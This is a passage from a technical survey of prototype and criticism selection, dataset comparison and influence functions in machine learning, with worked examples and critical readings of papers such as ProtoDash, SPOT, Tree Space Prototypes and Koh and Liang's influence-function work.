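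Near-duplicates make the guarantee much weaker. If two points have a similarity of 0.99, $c$ is at most 0.01, and ProtoDash's guaranteed score is less than 1% of the best score. So the kernel still matters, but a badly suited one now weakens the guarantee gradually instead of voiding it. For a photograph collection with many near-copies, the evidence for ProtoDash has to come from experiments.

### Are the least-weighted points criticisms?

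Gurumoorthy and colleagues present the weights as a way to find prototypes and criticisms in a single framework. They describe criticisms as the examples farthest from the prototypes, or the least-weighted ones.

The two descriptions can pick out different points. With three prototypes in the six-point example, the least-weighted is 12, the isolated point, as one would hope. If the search continues, it adds 7, and the weights of 6 and 7 become 1/6 each, the same as for 12. The fifth prototype is 0 (tied with 2), an ordinary member of the densest group, and its weight of 1/9 is now the lowest. A low weight can mean either that a point is rare or that it shares its region with other prototypes.

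Distance is more reliable for finding isolated points. With prototypes 1 and 6, the farthest point is 12, whatever their weights. But the farthest few points may all be nearly identical to one another, a problem that MMD-critic's diversity term addresses.

With weights, a user can also select two or three times as many prototypes as needed and keep those with the largest weights. Gurumoorthy and colleagues report better results on handwritten digits this way. But this step could discard the points that represent small groups, which is a drawback for someone who wants to understand a dataset.

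### Selection by optimal transport

Optimal transport measures how far apart two distributions are by the least effort needed to move one onto the other, where effort is the amount moved times the distance. *SPOT* applies this to prototypes on the grounds that MMD compares averages and so loses information about individual points. A transport plan shows which prototype represents which data point.

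If the weights are free, the best plan simply sends every data point to its most similar prototype. The score of a set $P$ is then

$$f(P)=\sum_{j=1}^n q_j\max_{i\in P}S_{ij},$$

where $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between candidate $i$ and data point $j$, and $q_j$ is the weight of the data point, usually $1/n$. A prototype's weight is the share of the data assigned to it. For the six points, $\{1,6,12\}$ is a best set of three, with weights 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which are the true shares of the groups. When the candidates are the data points themselves, this is the k-medoids problem.

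The score is submodular for any table of similarities, because a new prototype has fewer points left to improve when there are already many prototypes. Greedy search therefore has the 63% guarantee without conditions on a kernel. But the guarantee can be easy to meet if similarity is a constant minus distance, as *SPOT* suggests, with the constant larger than any distance in the table. With a constant just above 12 for the six points, the best three prototypes score about 11.5, and prototype 2 alone scores about 8.3, which is 72% of that.

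In *SPOT*'s tests on ImageNet, greedy transport selection took 55 seconds, compared with 711 for MMD-critic and 911 for ProtoDash.

Chanda, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) return to equal weights in *UniPROT*. They argue that people find weighted prototypes hard to interpret, and that prototypes from minority classes tend to get low weights. Their method minimises the transport distance with every prototype's weight fixed at $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of prototypes. This score has increasing returns, so they replace it with a submodular score that has the same best sets of size $k$. Greedy search then has the 63% guarantee.

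Equal weights fit the data less well when groups differ in size. With three prototypes for the six points, each must stand for exactly two points. The set $\{1,6,12\}$ then has a total transport distance of 10, compared with 3 when the weights are free. Seven other sets also have a total of 10, including $\{0,2,7\}$, which has two points from the densest group and leaves out 12. Free weights are useful only if they are shown with the prototypes, because a viewer who sees a row of pictures without numbers will probably treat them as equally important.

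### Covering the data instead of matching it

Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype Selection for Interpretable Classification*, start from labelled data and choose prototypes for each class. They draw a ball of fixed radius $\varepsilon$ around each prototype. The balls should cover as many points of the prototype's own class as possible and as few points of other classes as possible, and there should be few prototypes. The method minimises

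$$\sum_i\xi_i+\sum_i\eta_i+\lambda\,(\text{number of prototypes}).$$

Here $\xi_i$ is 1 if no prototype of the right class covers point $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\eta_i$ is the number of prototypes of other classes that cover it. Bien and Tibshirani usually set $\lambda=1/n$, so the number of prototypes only breaks ties. They choose the radius by cross-validation, testing classification accuracy on held-out data.

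This is a version of set cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets that together contain every item. It is NP-hard, so they offer two approximations. The first lets the yes-or-no choices take fractional values, solves this easier problem, and rounds the answer at random. The second, which they prefer, is a greedy search. It repeatedly adds the prototype with the best balance of newly covered points of its own class against covered points of other classes, and stops when no addition improves the total.

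To try this on the six points, let 0 and 1 have one label and 2, 6, 7 and 12 another, with a radius of 1.5. For the first class, the method chooses 0. Point 1 would also cover both members of the class, but its ball would include 2, from the other class. For the second class, the method chooses 6 (or 7) and 12. It leaves 2 uncovered because a prototype there would also cover 1, and the gain from covering 2 would not outweigh that mistake. MMD-critic, which does not use labels, chose 1 first.

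*Classification by Set Cover* (Bien and Tibshirani, 2009), which describes an earlier version of the method, makes the same contrast with k-medoids. Running k-medoids on each class separately ignores the other classes, and the resulting classifier does badly where classes overlap.

With coverage, the number of prototypes also reflects how varied a class is rather than how common it is, because once a ball covers a group, further copies of its members change nothing. Bien and Tibshirani's training set of 7,291 handwritten digits from US postal codes has roughly as many 0s as 1s, but their method chose many more 0s because people write 0 in more ways. In the example of 97 and 3 points, coverage would give each group one prototype, so a viewer would learn that both groups exist but not that one is about 32 times as large as the other.

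With $\lambda=1/n$, even an isolated point gets its own prototype if its ball contains no point of another class. Such a prototype may be an outlier that a viewer mistakes for a typical case. Raising $\lambda$ above 1 would prevent this, since each prototype would then have to cover at least two new points.

The method covers ambiguous cases poorly by design. For the digit 7, it chose examples with and without a serif but avoided any that looked too much like a 1. This gives a clear picture of each class, but someone investigating why a model misreads slanted 7s would want to see the examples it left out.

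Coverage has the advantage of needing only a table of dissimilarities, which don't have to obey the triangle inequality. Bien and Tibshirani also apply it to protein data stored as strings, which have no natural coordinates.

*Prototype Selection Using Topological Data Analysis* (Eckert, Ceyhan and Schenck, 2026) also concentrates on class boundaries but measures the shape of the data. It uses persistent homology, which connects points at steadily increasing distances and records when clusters merge and when loops appear and fill in. The method keeps the points involved in features that last for a chosen range of distances. One version adds the nearest points of other classes before looking for these features, and another makes points far from other classes enter later.

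On fifteen real datasets, the second version had the best average rank for preserving the loops in the training data, and the first chose the most consistent prototypes when the training data changed slightly. Neither led on classification accuracy. Both versions also select many prototypes. In one run on 800 simulated points, they kept 72 and 164, which is useful for shrinking a training set but too many for most people to study.

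### Representing one dataset with points from another

Prototypes can come from a different dataset than the one they represent. In ProtoDash, a user can take candidates from one dataset and compute $\mu_j$ as each candidate's average similarity to the points in a second dataset. The resulting score measures how well the first dataset can represent the second.

Gurumoorthy and colleagues used this to compare health questionnaires that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran in 2013–2014. Of the 43 questionnaires, which covered subjects such as diet, depression, occupation and income, they used the 40 without data problems. A public health expert wanted to know which questionnaires mattered most, so that people might have fewer to fill in, and which ones best represented each other.

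The researchers chose ten prototypes from each questionnaire and scored how well these represented each of the other 39. For every questionnaire, they ranked the others by how well their prototypes represented it. A questionnaire counted as important if its average rank was high, meaning its prototypes represented many others well.

They then compared the ten most important questionnaires with the expert's list of ten. ProtoDash and ProtoGreedy overlapped with the list more than the other methods. This is modest support, since it depends on one person's judgment and a list of ten. Two random lists of ten from 40 would share 2.5 questionnaires on average.

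The Early Childhood questionnaire, which asks about the circumstances of a child's birth, best represented Income, followed by Occupation. Gurumoorthy and colleagues describe this as a finding that early childhood "most affects" income and say a recent study validates it. Their support is a remark by the expert and a 2016 article in *The Atlantic* about declining social mobility, "Poor at 20, Poor for Life".

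The ranking compares the overall patterns of answers in two datasets, so it is not evidence of a causal effect. The score does not link one person's childhood to that person's later income or adjust for anything that might influence both.

The ranking does have a direction, since A may represent B better than B represents A, but this direction isn't causal either. The dataset $\{1,6\}$ can represent $\{1\}$ perfectly but not vice versa, simply because $\{1,6\}$ is broader. To measure similarity, ProtoDash also requires both datasets to have the same features, and Gurumoorthy and colleagues don't explain how they made answers to different questionnaires comparable. The result could suggest a hypothesis for a proper study, which is the use they describe for such insights elsewhere in the paper.

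*SPOT* reports a test with a clearer right answer. Each method selects labelled photographs from one source, such as Amazon product pages, to represent photographs of the same kinds of object from another, such as a webcam. A classifier then uses the selected photographs to label the second set. Average accuracy over twelve pairs of sources was 86% for greedy transport selection, 73% for MMD-critic and 72% for ProtoDash. Part of the gap arises because greedy transport selection also uses its transport plan to shift the prototypes towards the second source. With a similar step added, MMD-critic reached 77% and ProtoDash 75%.

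### Showing how two datasets differ

Prototypes can also show where two datasets differ. In *What is Different Between These Datasets?*, Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2025) assign every data point to its closest prototype, then compare the two datasets prototype by prototype. The difference in the share of points assigned to a prototype shows whether that kind of example is more common in one dataset. The difference in those points' average distance from the prototype shows whether one dataset's examples fit it less closely.

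They applied this to men and women in data from the 1994 US census, using age, years of education and whether income was at least $50,000. The nine prototypes were made-up profiles rather than real data points, and combined low, medium and high ages and education levels. The profile of a 40-year-old with a bachelor's degree and a high income attracted a much smaller share of the women than of the men. With only three features, an ordinary table of counts would have shown the same difference.

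The approach is more useful for data that doesn't fit in a simple table, such as sound. In one case study, Babbar and colleagues compared 928 recordings of 24 human speakers with 864 recordings of 58 computer-generated voices. Both sets used the same two sentences, spoken in neutral, happy, sad and angry tones. The researchers found it hard to hear any difference between the sets and didn't know in advance whether there was one.

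They took a neural network already trained on audio and trained it further to tell the two datasets apart by comparing parts of each recording with half-second prototypes. The network learned these prototypes during training and ended up with four human ones and three machine ones.

Some of the human prototypes were silence, because the people paused before speaking while the generated voices started at once. The generated prototypes also had more regular waveforms, with volume that changed more gradually. Babbar and colleagues suggest making the generated speech more realistic by adding a random pause at the start and some variation in frequency and volume.

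The silence is a real difference between the datasets, and anyone training a detector of artificial speech on these recordings would want to know that it could succeed by detecting the silence. Babbar and colleagues attribute the silence to how humans speak, but it could equally come from how someone recorded and trimmed the files. The prototypes don't show which explanation is correct.

The network learned its similarity measure from the two datasets, so this selection is not strictly model-agnostic, although Babbar and colleagues use that term for their general aim. The network was also trained to separate the datasets, so it favours features that differ between them, and the prototypes could leave out a sound that is typical of both.

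Two of their other case studies had known answers. In one, they built two sets of mammograms that differed in breast density, and the prototypes showed this difference, both initially and in all five repetitions with resampled patients. In the other, they compared pictures of office and household objects, using 200 prototypes for each set. The prototypes included all 30 kinds of office object and 34 of the 35 kinds of household object, though a person would have to look through 400 pictures to see them. Babbar and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard way to evaluate explanations of whole datasets, and they suggest building benchmarks from pairs of datasets with known differences.

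## Choosing examples by how the trained model sees the data

Most of the methods so far use a similarity measure that the user chooses before looking at any model, so their summaries describe the data. A trained model may group the same data differently. Suppose again that 0 and 1 have one label and 2, 6, 7 and 12 another, and that a classifier separates them with a cut at 1.5. It treats 2 and 12 alike, although they are ten units apart, and it separates 1 from 2, which are neighbours. With prototypes 1 and 6, MMD-critic picked 12 as the criticism. Someone checking this classifier would learn more from 1 and 2, because a small shift in the cut would change the predicted label of one of them.

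Model-specific selection takes into account how the model groups the data. In *Tree Space Prototypes*, Tan, Soloviev and colleagues (2020) applied it to two models that each told handwritten 4s from 9s with 97% accuracy. The models grouped the images differently, and their prototypes also differed.

With this approach, the user needs access to the model and has to repeat the selection whenever someone retrains it. The summary is also no longer a reliable guide to the data, since it may leave out a kind of example that the model doesn't distinguish from the others.

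### Using the model's internal features

A neural network computes an embedding of each input at every layer. The simplest way to make the choice of examples depend on the model is to run MMD-critic or k-medoids on the embeddings from one layer instead of on the raw data.

*Provenance Networks* (2025) does something similar with 5,842 training images of the digit 4. It groups them with k-means, using the features in a network's second-to-last layer, and shows the four training images closest to the centre of each group. The groups correspond to different ways of writing a 4. *TraNCE* uses a network's feature maps to find parts of images that are typical of a concept, such as an eye or an ear.

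Stock and Cisse (2017) object in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* that hidden features reflect the classifier's decisions only indirectly. Suppose the last hidden layer has two numbers and the output depends only on the first. Images with features (1, 0) and (1, 10) then get the same output but are far apart in feature space, so the method may choose a separate prototype for each. Distances between features depend on what the network has encoded, including information that doesn't affect its decisions.

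### Counting shared leaves in a forest

A decision tree sorts an input through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches an end point, called a leaf, which determines the prediction. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, each trained on a random resample of the data. Leo Breiman and Adele Cutler, who wrote the original software, defined the proximity of two points as the share of trees in which they reach the same leaf:

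$$\mathrm{prox}(x,y)=\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}\mathbb 1[x\text{ and }y\text{ reach the same leaf of tree }i].$$

Here $t$ is the number of trees, and the bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Proximity is a valid kernel, so MMD-critic can use it directly. For k-medoids, the distance is one minus the proximity.

In an example forest of four trees fitted to the six points, three trees cut at 1.5. The fourth happened to get a resample without the point 2, so it cuts at 3.5, halfway between 1 and 6.

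| Pair | Distance on the line | Proximity in the forest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 2 and 6 | 4 | 3/4 |
| 6 and 12 | 6 | 1 |

The points 6, 7 and 12 now tie as the best medoid for the second class. The isolated point, 12, is now as typical as any other because the forest never separates it from 6 and 7.

Breiman and Cutler also described a way to find prototypes, which Kuchar (2026) quotes in *RFX-Fuse*. For each class, they find the case with the most members of that class among its $k$ nearest neighbours by proximity, then take the median of each variable over those neighbours. R Documentation's *Prototypes of groups* calls the results "very similar to medoids", but they need not be real data points. A patient record built this way could combine a typical age and a typical blood pressure that no patient in the data has together.

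Their outlier score is the forest's nearest equivalent to a criticism. Before a final rescaling, a point's score is the size of its class divided by the sum of its squared proximities to the other members of the class. In the four-tree forest, point 2 scores 2.37, and points 6, 7 and 12 each score 1.56. The outlier is therefore 2, the point closest to the other class, and not 12. Like other outlier scores, this one doesn't depend on the prototypes.

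Tan and colleagues choose real data points as prototypes, using k-medoids within each class. Their greedy method, SM-A, adds each new prototype to whichever class benefits most, so a varied class gets more prototypes than a uniform one. They also extend proximity to boosted trees, which are trained one at a time to correct the errors of earlier trees. This version of proximity gives more weight to trees that contribute more to the prediction.

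They tested the prototypes with a nearest-prototype classifier. The table shows its balanced accuracy, which weights both classes equally, with the number of prototypes in brackets.

| Task | MMD-critic, ordinary distance | MMD-critic, forest distance | SM-A, forest distance | The forest itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.88 (60) | 0.92 (19) | 0.92 (11) | 0.92 |
| Diabetes | 0.66 (29) | 0.68 (36) | 0.77 (4) | 0.72 |
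| Reoffending risk | 0.51 (49) | 0.62 (32) | 0.57 (15) | 0.56 |
| Heart catheterisation | 0.60 (5) | 0.68 (3) | 0.68 (9) | 0.68 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 0.92 (384) | 0.96 (65) | 0.97 (163) | 0.97 |
| Guitars and mandolins | 0.78 (64) | 0.81 (6) | 0.79 (15) | 0.81 |

Switching MMD-critic from ordinary distance to forest distance raised its accuracy on all six tasks. But the classifier also uses forest distance to find the prototype closest to a new case, so some of the improvement comes from the distance rather than the choice of prototypes. A doctor comparing a patient with the prototypes by eye would not have that distance to use.

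Prototypes can also give high accuracy without being typical. Tan and colleagues tried another method, which adds whichever point raises accuracy most. On the digits, it needed only 18 prototypes to reach an accuracy of 0.97, but they lay along the border between the 4s and the 9s. These prototypes helped tell the classes apart but represented them poorly. The average forest distance from an image to its nearest prototype was 0.61, compared with 0.23 for SM-A.

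Forest distances depend on training settings as well as on patterns in the data. On the digits, the boosted trees were three levels deep, while the forest's trees averaged about eleven. Shallower trees have fewer leaves, so more points share a leaf. Limiting the forest to three levels made its groups more compact, but they still differed from the boosted trees' groups.

### Stopping rules and feature importance

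With SM-A, the user chooses the number of prototypes. *A-PETE* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2024) sets it automatically by comparing the improvement from each new prototype with the improvement from the one before. In the paper's pseudocode, the search stops when the two differ by less than a set fraction, 5% by default.

This rule can stop too early, because two successive improvements can be similar while both are still large. For example, a dataset might have three groups of equal size, each made up of identical points and at the maximum distance from the other two. The first two prototypes would bring the same improvement, so the search would stop before the third group gets a prototype.

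In Karolczak and Stefanowski's tests on six datasets, A-PETE chose 5 to 23 prototypes. Its accuracy was within about two percentage points of the forest's on five of them. On the sixth, which concerned reoffending, A-PETE and the two older methods scored about 0.3, while the forest scored 0.66.

A prototype with thirty features can still be hard to interpret. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Alike Parts*, therefore highlight the features that matter most to the model's predictions for both the new case and its nearest prototype. They also add feature importance to the selection objective, which becomes

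$$\sum_{i}\min_{p\in P}\bigl(d(x_i,p)+\beta\,\mathrm{fi}(x_i,p)\bigr).$$

The term $\mathrm{fi}$ measures how much the important features of a point overlap with those of its prototype, and $\beta$ sets the term's weight. The stated aim is for different prototypes to highlight different features. But the term compares each point with its own prototype, not the prototypes with one another, so it can only encourage diversity indirectly. Because the objective penalises overlap, it also favours prototypes that share fewer important features with the points they represent. This conflicts with the first part of the method, which relies on shared features.

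Karolczak and Stefanowski tested three selection algorithms and two measures of feature importance on six datasets with 7 to 31 features. They measured fidelity, the share of test cases in which the nearest prototype's label matches the forest's prediction. On a dataset about apple quality, adding the new term to A-PETE raised fidelity from 0.787 to 0.864. Adding it to SM-A, with the same data and importance measure, lowered fidelity from 0.787 to 0.611.

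They report a positive trend overall ($p\approx0.068$), but their results table shows little sign of one. Fidelity rose in 15 of the 36 comparisons, fell in 15 and stayed the same in 6. They also report the settings that gave the highest fidelity on the test set, which favours the version with more settings to adjust. The results support their more modest conclusion that greater feature diversity need not reduce fidelity, although it sometimes did. They have not yet tested whether the highlighted features help people.

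### Comparing points by their pull on the parameters

The Fisher kernel works with any model that assigns probabilities and has gradients. For each example $x_i$, let

$$g_i=\nabla_\theta\log p(x_i\mid\theta)\big|_{\theta=\hat\theta},$$

where $\hat\theta$ stands for the fitted parameters. This gradient is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to fit $x_i$ better, and its length shows how strongly the example pulls. The kernel is

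$$\kappa(x_i,x_j)=g_i^\top \mathcal I^{-1}g_j.$$

The Fisher information matrix $\mathcal I$ is the average of $gg^\top$ over the data. It rescales the comparison so that a few directions with large gradients don't dominate. A common shortcut leaves it out, but Khanna, Kim and colleagues (2018) kept it in *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* after finding that the shortcut significantly changed their method's performance.

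They illustrate the Fisher kernel with a logistic regression fitted to 1,200 points scattered over a square, each with one of two labels. For one chosen point, a Gaussian kernel picks the 40 nearest points whatever their labels, and changing $\gamma$ would not alter the selection because it does not affect the order of the neighbours. The Fisher kernel picks a different 40 because it also depends on each point's label and how well the model fits it.

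In logistic regression, the gradient for a point is $(y-p)x$, where $y$ is the label (0 or 1) and $p$ is the predicted probability of label 1. On the decision boundary $p$ is 1/2, so the gradient is $x/2$ or $-x/2$, not zero as Khanna and colleagues state. The gradient is near zero for points that the model labels correctly with near certainty, so the Fisher kernel gives those points the least weight.

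To select examples, Khanna and colleagues look for training points that represent a set of test points. Let $z_i$ be the average similarity of training point $i$ to the test points, and let $K_S$ be the table of similarities among the selected points $S$. Their greedy search maximises

$$z_S^\top K_S^{-1}z_S.$$

This score comes from Bayesian quadrature, which estimates an average over many points from a weighted sum over a few. The uncertainty of the estimate is a constant minus the score. The score is also closely related to ProtoDash's. If ProtoDash allowed negative weights, the best weights would be $K_S^{-1}z_S$, and its maximum would be half of this score. With the kernel from the six-point example, the score for using points 1, 6 and 12 to represent all six is $1/9+1/16+1/36=29/144$. Subtracting this from 1/4 gives 7/144, the squared discrepancy that ProtoDash reached.

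If weights can be negative, a training point that pulls the parameters the opposite way from the test points can score as highly as one that pulls the same way. This is because the score for a single selected point is $z_i^2/\kappa(x_i,x_i)$, and the square removes the sign. A viewer would need to see the sign of the weight to tell the two apart.

A more serious limitation is that the method can fail to summarise the training data itself. When training reaches the best fit with no penalty on the parameters, the gradients of all the training examples add up to zero. Every training point then has an average Fisher similarity of zero to the training set, so the method cannot identify some points as more typical than others. It therefore needs a separate set to represent, such as validation data or the model's mistakes. In practice, it describes a chosen group of predictions, which falls between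 describing the whole model and tracing a single output.

### Removing the selected points, and replacing the full dataset

Khanna and colleagues present influence functions as a special case of their method. They first tested the method on a network trained to read handwritten digits, which correctly labelled 98.89% of the 4s and 9s in the test set. They selected the 300 training images that their method rated most responsible for the network's errors on these digits. They then removed the top 50, 100, 200 or 300 and retrained the network each time.

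Accuracy improved with up to 200 images removed and then fell with 300, most likely because the last hundred included too many useful examples. Removing the same numbers at random generally lowered accuracy. Removing just the 50 most badly written digits, picked by hand from the 300, worked about as well as removing the top 100 but not as well as removing the top 200, so some harmful examples didn't look bad to a person.

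The experiment supports a causal claim because Khanna and colleagues retrained the network. But they used its mistakes on the test set to choose which training images to remove, then measured the improvement on the same test set. The original network made only around 22 mistakes on about 2,000 test images of 4s and 9s. A fresh test set would show whether the improvement carries over to new images.

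They also looked for mislabelled emails in a spam dataset. They kept 500 of its 4,137 training emails as clean data and flipped 20% of the labels on the rest. They then used their method to find training emails responsible for errors on a small correctly labelled set. This found more of the flipped labels than ranking emails by self-influence, which is an example's influence on the model's loss on that same example. The comparison somewhat favours their method, since self-influence makes no direct use of those errors.

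A third test compared the selected points with coresets, which are small, usually weighted subsets chosen so that training on them gives nearly the same result as training on all the data. Khanna and colleagues used two datasets. One had 26,733 chemicals, and the other had 581,012 records for predicting tree types, of which they used 20,000 for training. They trained a logistic regression on subsets of each size, and their selected points gave better predictions on unseen data than coresets or random subsets.

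A coreset is meant to save training time, whereas Fisher-kernel selection has a different purpose and requires training a model first. It also used validation data to decide which points to keep. The result shows that a trained model can be used to find a small set that is good for training a similar model, but that set may be too large or unclear for a person to read.

### Choosing examples by how easily their labels change

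Stock and Cisse choose examples directly by an image classifier's decisions. They use an adversarial attack, which makes changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice but increase the classifier's error. They apply the attack in small steps. Images that keep their correct label after ten steps are prototypes, and images that change label after one step are criticisms. They also tried a simpler rule based on the classifier's confidence, with prototypes above a probability of about 0.9 and criticisms below about 0.1.

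The number of steps roughly measures how far an image is from the classifier's decision boundary, not how typical it is. In the earlier example with the cut at 1.5, if each step moves a point 0.6 units towards the cut, the points 1 and 2 change label after one step, so they are the criticisms. Only 12 keeps its label for ten steps, so this isolated point becomes the sole prototype. The method also has no diversity term, so a set of very robust photographs could all look alike.

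Stock and Cisse used this method to examine how the network ResNet-101 recognises basketball photographs. They compared the training images for this class with a small selection of prototypes and criticisms. The percentages in each row can add up to more than 100 because one photograph can show several people.

| Basketball photographs | At least one Black person | At least one white person |
|---|---|---|
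| Training images | 53% | 55% |
| Prototypes | 78% | 44% |
| Criticisms | about 20% | 90% |

If the inspected examples are representative, photographs showing a Black person were about three times as likely to be prototypes as those without one, and photographs showing a white person were about seven times as likely to be criticisms as those without one. This is evidence that the network's "basketball" label was more stable for photographs of Black people.

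Something other than skin colour could have caused the difference. Photographs of professional games may differ from casual ones in clothing, lighting and background, and any of these could be associated with who appears in them. Stock and Cisse therefore collected pairs of similar photographs from the internet in which the main visible difference was the people's skin colour. In the pairs they display, the network labelled every photograph of Black people as basketball and gave the others different labels. This strengthens the case that skin colour was the cause, but they chose the pairs themselves, and the photographs in a pair can still differ in other ways. Editing only the skin colour in a large random sample of photographs would be a better test.

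They don't know why the network behaves this way, but suggest that Black people may appear more often in basketball photographs than in other classes. Suppose that 5% of photographs in the other classes show a Black person and 40% show a white person. Seeing a Black person would multiply the odds that a photograph belongs to the basketball class by about 11, and seeing a white person would multiply them by 1.4. The network could learn this association even if the basketball training photographs were balanced. A summary of those photographs alone would also look balanced, which is a good reason to use the model when choosing examples.

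### From small sets to scores for every example

Researchers still develop forest prototypes, as *Alike Parts* shows, but much recent work on image models gives every training example a score instead of selecting a small set. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, took up Stock and Cisse's idea and compared five ways to measure how well a dataset represents an example:

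- how large an adversarial change it takes to alter the label;
- how much the prediction changes after further training on other data;
- how far different models agree about the example;
- how confident they are on average;
- whether models still learn it when training adds noise to protect the privacy of individual examples.

The five scores were strongly correlated, but the cases where they differed were informative. Models were very confident about handwritten 1s, yet small changes to the image could easily change the predicted label, so a score based on adversarial robustness would make ordinary 1s look atypical. Models were also confident about some images labelled as shirts that looked like dresses, but these ranked low on other scores. Carlini and colleagues call them memorised exceptions. They rejected the size of an example's gradient as a score because it varied greatly between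 trained models.

A widely used later measure, the memorisation score, asks how much a model's success on an example depends on having trained on it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives the definition as

$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=P(\text{correct on }i\mid\text{trained with }i)-P(\text{correct on }i\mid\text{trained without }i).$$

If models label a photograph correctly 95% of the time when it is in their training data and 30% of the time when it isn't, the photograph's score is 0.65. Typical examples tend to score near zero, because models can learn to label them from similar examples.

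Computing the memorisation score exactly means retraining without each example, so researchers use substitutes that need less compute. One is the average loss on the example during training. Another, EL2N, measures the distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) cites a rank correlation of 0.78 between EL2N and the memorisation score. For diffusion models, which generate images, *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the curvature of the loss around each training image. In one experiment, removing the ten most memorised images from a set of 1,024 and retraining reduced both the average curvature and the share of memorisation.

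*APEX* (2026) explains that high-scoring examples include valid rare cases as well as noisy ones, so deleting them all may remove the cases the model most needs. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) averages several difficulty scores because each captures a different aspect of difficulty. But averaging hides the disagreements between scores that Carlini and colleagues used to distinguish kinds of unusual examples.

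The scores still depend on the model. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) found that two image networks agreed only partly about which examples were hard. It also tested training the networks more on some examples than others, based on estimates of how quickly the networks forgot each one. None of the 48 comparisons showed a reliable benefit over treating all examples equally.

Atypical examples can be more useful for deciding which new data to label. *SAMOSA* (Kim, Khanna and Agiollo, 2025) explicitly builds on the idea of criticisms. It trains one network in the ordinary way and another with a method that favours solutions less sensitive to small changes in the parameters, then requests labels for the examples on which the two networks' predictions differ most. This improved accuracy by up to 3% over earlier methods. The examples are selected for people to label, not to explain the model.

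Researchers can now summarise a text dataset in words by using features inside a language model. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) pass documents through a language model, then use a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the model's internal numbers into features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. Another language model names each feature from phrases that do and don't activate it. Comparing how often each feature appears in two collections shows how they differ.

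Jiang and colleagues found, for example, that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other models. They also found that Tulu-3's training data linked specially formatted maths prompts to the phrase "I hope it is correct", and that Tulu-3 had learned this link. Finding differences this way cost between a half and an eighth as much as asking a language model to compare the texts directly. The model used to read the texts need not be the one that produced them or trained on them, so its features describe the data but do not necessarily show how the model under study groups them.

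## Tracing one prediction to the training examples that shaped it

Per-prediction attribution concerns what a model would have predicted without a particular training example, which a dataset summary does not address. For a given training procedure, this question has a definite answer. Anyone with the data and enough computing power can remove the example, retrain the model and compare the two predictions.

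### The case for starting from a prediction

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought influence functions into modern machine learning. In an experiment that shows why someone might need them, they used logistic regression to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The training data covered about 20,000 patients, including 24 children, 3 of whom had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not, leaving 4 children, 3 of whom had returned. The model trained on the remaining data misclassified many children in the test set.

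The cause was hard to see from the model's parameters, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child. But when Koh and Liang computed every patient's influence on the prediction for one misclassified child, the four children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. A dataset summary could easily miss four patients in 20,000, and even a summary that included them would not link them to the errors.

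Attribution can also show that two models reach the same answer in different ways. Koh and Liang trained two classifiers on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, then picked a photograph of a fish that both labelled correctly. For the classifier that compared raw pixels, the influential training photographs had similar pixels to the chosen one, and the helpful ones were mostly of fish. For the classifier built on a neural network's features, some of the most helpful photographs were of dogs.

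They then used a variant of the influence formula to calculate how to change a training photograph, too slightly for a person to notice, so as to raise the loss on one chosen test photograph. They attacked 591 correct predictions separately, retraining only the network's last layer. Changing a single training photograph flipped 335 of the predictions, and changing ten flipped all but one. This is good evidence that the formula identifies causes, at least when only the last layer is trained.

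### Deriving the influence function

Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss on example $z$ when the model has parameters $\theta$. Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over the $n$ training examples,

$$R(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nL(z_i,\theta).$$

To measure the effect of one example $z$, give it a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ and minimise again:

$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon=\arg\min_\theta\;R(\theta)+\varepsilon L(z,\theta).$$

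Setting $\varepsilon=-1/n$ would cancel the example's share of the average, which is the same as removing it. At the new minimum the gradient must be zero, so

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\varepsilon)=0.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is small, the new parameters are close to the old ones. Write $\Delta=\hat\theta_\varepsilon-\hat\theta$ for the difference, and approximate each gradient by its value at $\hat\theta$ plus its rate of change times $\Delta$:

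$$\nabla R(\hat\theta)+\varepsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)+\left[H+\varepsilon\nabla^2L(z,\hat\theta)\right]\Delta\approx0.$$

Here $H=\nabla^2R(\hat\theta)$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The first term is zero because $\hat\theta$ minimises $R$. The term containing both $\varepsilon$ and $\Delta$ multiplies two small quantities, so it can be dropped. Solving for $\Delta$ gives

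$$\Delta\approx-\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The last step is the chain rule, which turns a change in the parameters into a change in the loss on a test example:

$$\left.\frac{dL(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_\varepsilon)}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0}=-\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Multiplying this by $-1/n$ estimates how the test loss would change if $z$ were removed. The training gradient measures how sensitive the loss on $z$ is to each parameter. The inverse Hessian converts that gradient into a parameter change, which is larger in directions where the training loss has little curvature. The test gradient converts the parameter change into a change in the test loss. Replacing the test gradient with the gradient of the prediction gives the change in the prediction instead.

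The formula has the same shape as the Fisher kernel, which also places an inverse matrix between two gradients. When the test example and the training example are the same, the formula gives that example's self-influence. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails and found the errors faster by checking emails in order of self-influence than by checking those with the highest loss.

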